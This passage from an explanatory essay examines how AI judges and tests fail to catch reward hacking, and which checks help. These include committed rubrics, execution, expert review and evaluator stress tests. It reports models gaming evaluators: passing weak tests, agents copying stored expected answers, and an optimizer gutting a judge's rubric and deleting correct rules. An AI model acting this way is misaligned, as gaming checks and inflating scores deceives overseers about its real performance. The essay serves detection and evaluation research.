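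So even the larger judges overstated the pass rate by more than 20 points. Two correct programs, unlike two numbers, rarely match exactly, so the judge has to decide whether they do the same thing. The ceiling doesn't apply to that decision, and a plausible program can mislead the judge here too.

Shared misconceptions are a problem even for exact answers. A judge that has learned the same falsehood as the model will reach the same wrong answer without any anchoring. The ceiling still holds, but the false-positive rate rises towards it. When two models both failed a multiple-choice question in Kim and colleagues' Helm data, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. At that rate, a judge that failed 40% of the questions the model got wrong would accept about 24% of the wrong answers (0.4 × 0.6). Training against this judge could push the rate higher by teaching the model the judge's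 misconceptions, and the resulting errors would probably also fool other judges with the same misconceptions.

### Essays, advice and other open-ended work

The judge in Arena-Hard, the benchmark introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), is told to write its own answer before comparing two responses. But an essay has no single right answer, so the judge can't reject an essay for differing from its own, and its verdict is still an opinion about the text it is shown. GPT-4.1 rated Liu and colleagues' self-praising refusals highly on this benchmark, though the instructions may have changed by then.

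*BLEUBERI* (2025) instead does the comparison with a formula that rewards a model for sharing words and phrases with reference answers written in advance. Self-praise would earn little reward unless the reference also contained it. However, a false sentence can share nearly all its words with a true one, so the method should miss many factual errors. A model can also learn to use the phrases that most reference answers contain.

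Other projects fix the criteria in advance. *L2-Bench* (2026) does this for language-teaching tasks, and its best judge agreed with human raters on 91.1% of verdicts. Nobody had tuned those responses to fool the judge, so this agreement doesn't show that the criteria would resist exploits. The judge still has to read the response to apply the criteria, so the response can still anchor its verdict. Different judges can also misapply the same criteria in the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, found that language-model judges repeated most of the classifier Jev's confident errors.

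Fixed criteria should stop a response from winning on tone alone, but they miss anything not on the list. Mahmoud and colleagues' model, for example, earned credit by adding more and more claims. The judge would come closer to committing to its own answer first if, before reading a response, it wrote down the facts or tests that a good response must satisfy. Zhou leaves committed rubrics and executable tests to future work.

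A judge with a search tool can look up a citation and find that it doesn't exist, but it may anchor on whatever it reads first. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), models searched for evidence on a question and found the same documents in different orders. Nine models adopted the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points, when the document supporting it came first. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the order made no detectable difference for nine of ten. It may therefore be safer to collect the sources before the judge starts forming a view.

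### Running the code

Running a program shows what it does, so clean structure and reassuring comments don't affect the result. Running it catches many errors that reading misses, including those in the incorrect programs that Zhou's judges accepted.

Tests can only catch faults in the behavior they exercise. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a model learned to write programs that passed two simple tests but often failed the full set. Wahi describes a service that never released the memory it used, so it would eventually crash under heavy load. A human expert gave it 1 out of 5 for robustness, but a judge gave it 4, and it would probably have passed a short test too.

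The machinery around a test can fail as well. Wahi ran systems that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions to score higher, mostly for reviewing contracts, and reports several such failures:

- Agents with access to files found stored copies of the expected answers and scored 100% on 47 cases. Without that access, they scored 68.1%.
- An optimizer replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The software couldn't read the judge's replies and filled in a default score of 3 out of 5, which happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real verdicts had been.
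- A fault in the data marked a contract without required tax clauses as compliant. The optimizer then deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions.

A second judge using the same expected answers would probably have accepted the copied answers too. One case exposed the copying because the agents gave its faulty expected answer, which no honest agent could produce. Wahi now plants such cases and treats a perfect score as a sign of cheating.

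### Experts with time and sources

An expert who isn't rushed can redo a calculation or look up a reference. This should catch invented evidence and well-hidden mistakes, including many that hurried raters miss. Hosking and colleagues, for example, found many factual errors that their crowdworkers had missed in assertive answers.

Expertise alone does not prevent anchoring on a suggested answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

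Experts should therefore also reach their own verdict first. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged the guilt of defendants with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgment. People's answers can also influence an AI's. In a trial in *From Tool to Teammate*, an AI that had seen a clinician's three diagnoses repeated all of them in 48% of the sampled cases. When the AI answered independently, its list contained all three in only 3%.

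Committing to an answer first has a drawback for people, as it does for judges. Clinicians interviewed for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* tended to stick to their own first diagnosis after seeing the model's suggestions, so an expert who starts out wrong may reject a right answer. Experts will also miss errors that their whole profession makes. Because their time is expensive, they review few outputs and could easily miss an exploit aimed at 2% of users.

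### Changing the surface to see whether the score follows

An evaluator stress test changes a feature that shouldn't affect the score and measures whether it does. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make five versions of an answer with different formatting, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and five with the same formatting but different wording. They record the average drop in the judge's score for each set and calculate

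G = format drop / (format drop + content drop)

A G above about 0.6 suggests that the answer got its score from its formatting. In one of their examples, a judge gave 8.2 out of 10 to a repetitive summary full of headers and bullet points, while people gave it 5.1. The format drop was 0.31 and the content drop was −0.12, meaning that rewording raised the score, so G is about 1.6. For a clear summary that both the judge and people liked, the drops were 0.08 and 0.15, so G is about 0.35.

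The stress test needs no second evaluator and no correct answer, so it works on essays. But it detects little besides formatting exploits. The table compares the share of each kind of exploit caught by the stress test with the share caught by a method that tracks during training whether the judge's scores still agree with human ratings.

| Exploit | Stress test | Tracking agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
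| Formatting | 76.4% | 48.2% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Sycophantic agreement | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% |

Changing the format of an answer that contains an invented citation doesn't change the judge's score, because the citation is just as false in a paragraph as in a bullet point. Rewording the answer doesn't help catch it either, because the reworded versions are meant to keep the same claims. A solution with one wrong sum would go undetected for the same reason.

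Akter and colleagues recommend combining both methods with a check on reasoning. They report that this combination caught 78.6% of the exploits that human annotators had found, and that about a quarter of its alarms were false. But tracking agreement with people works only if the exploit doesn't fool them too, so it would probably miss the convincing replies that led some of Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers to prefer a misconception to its correction.
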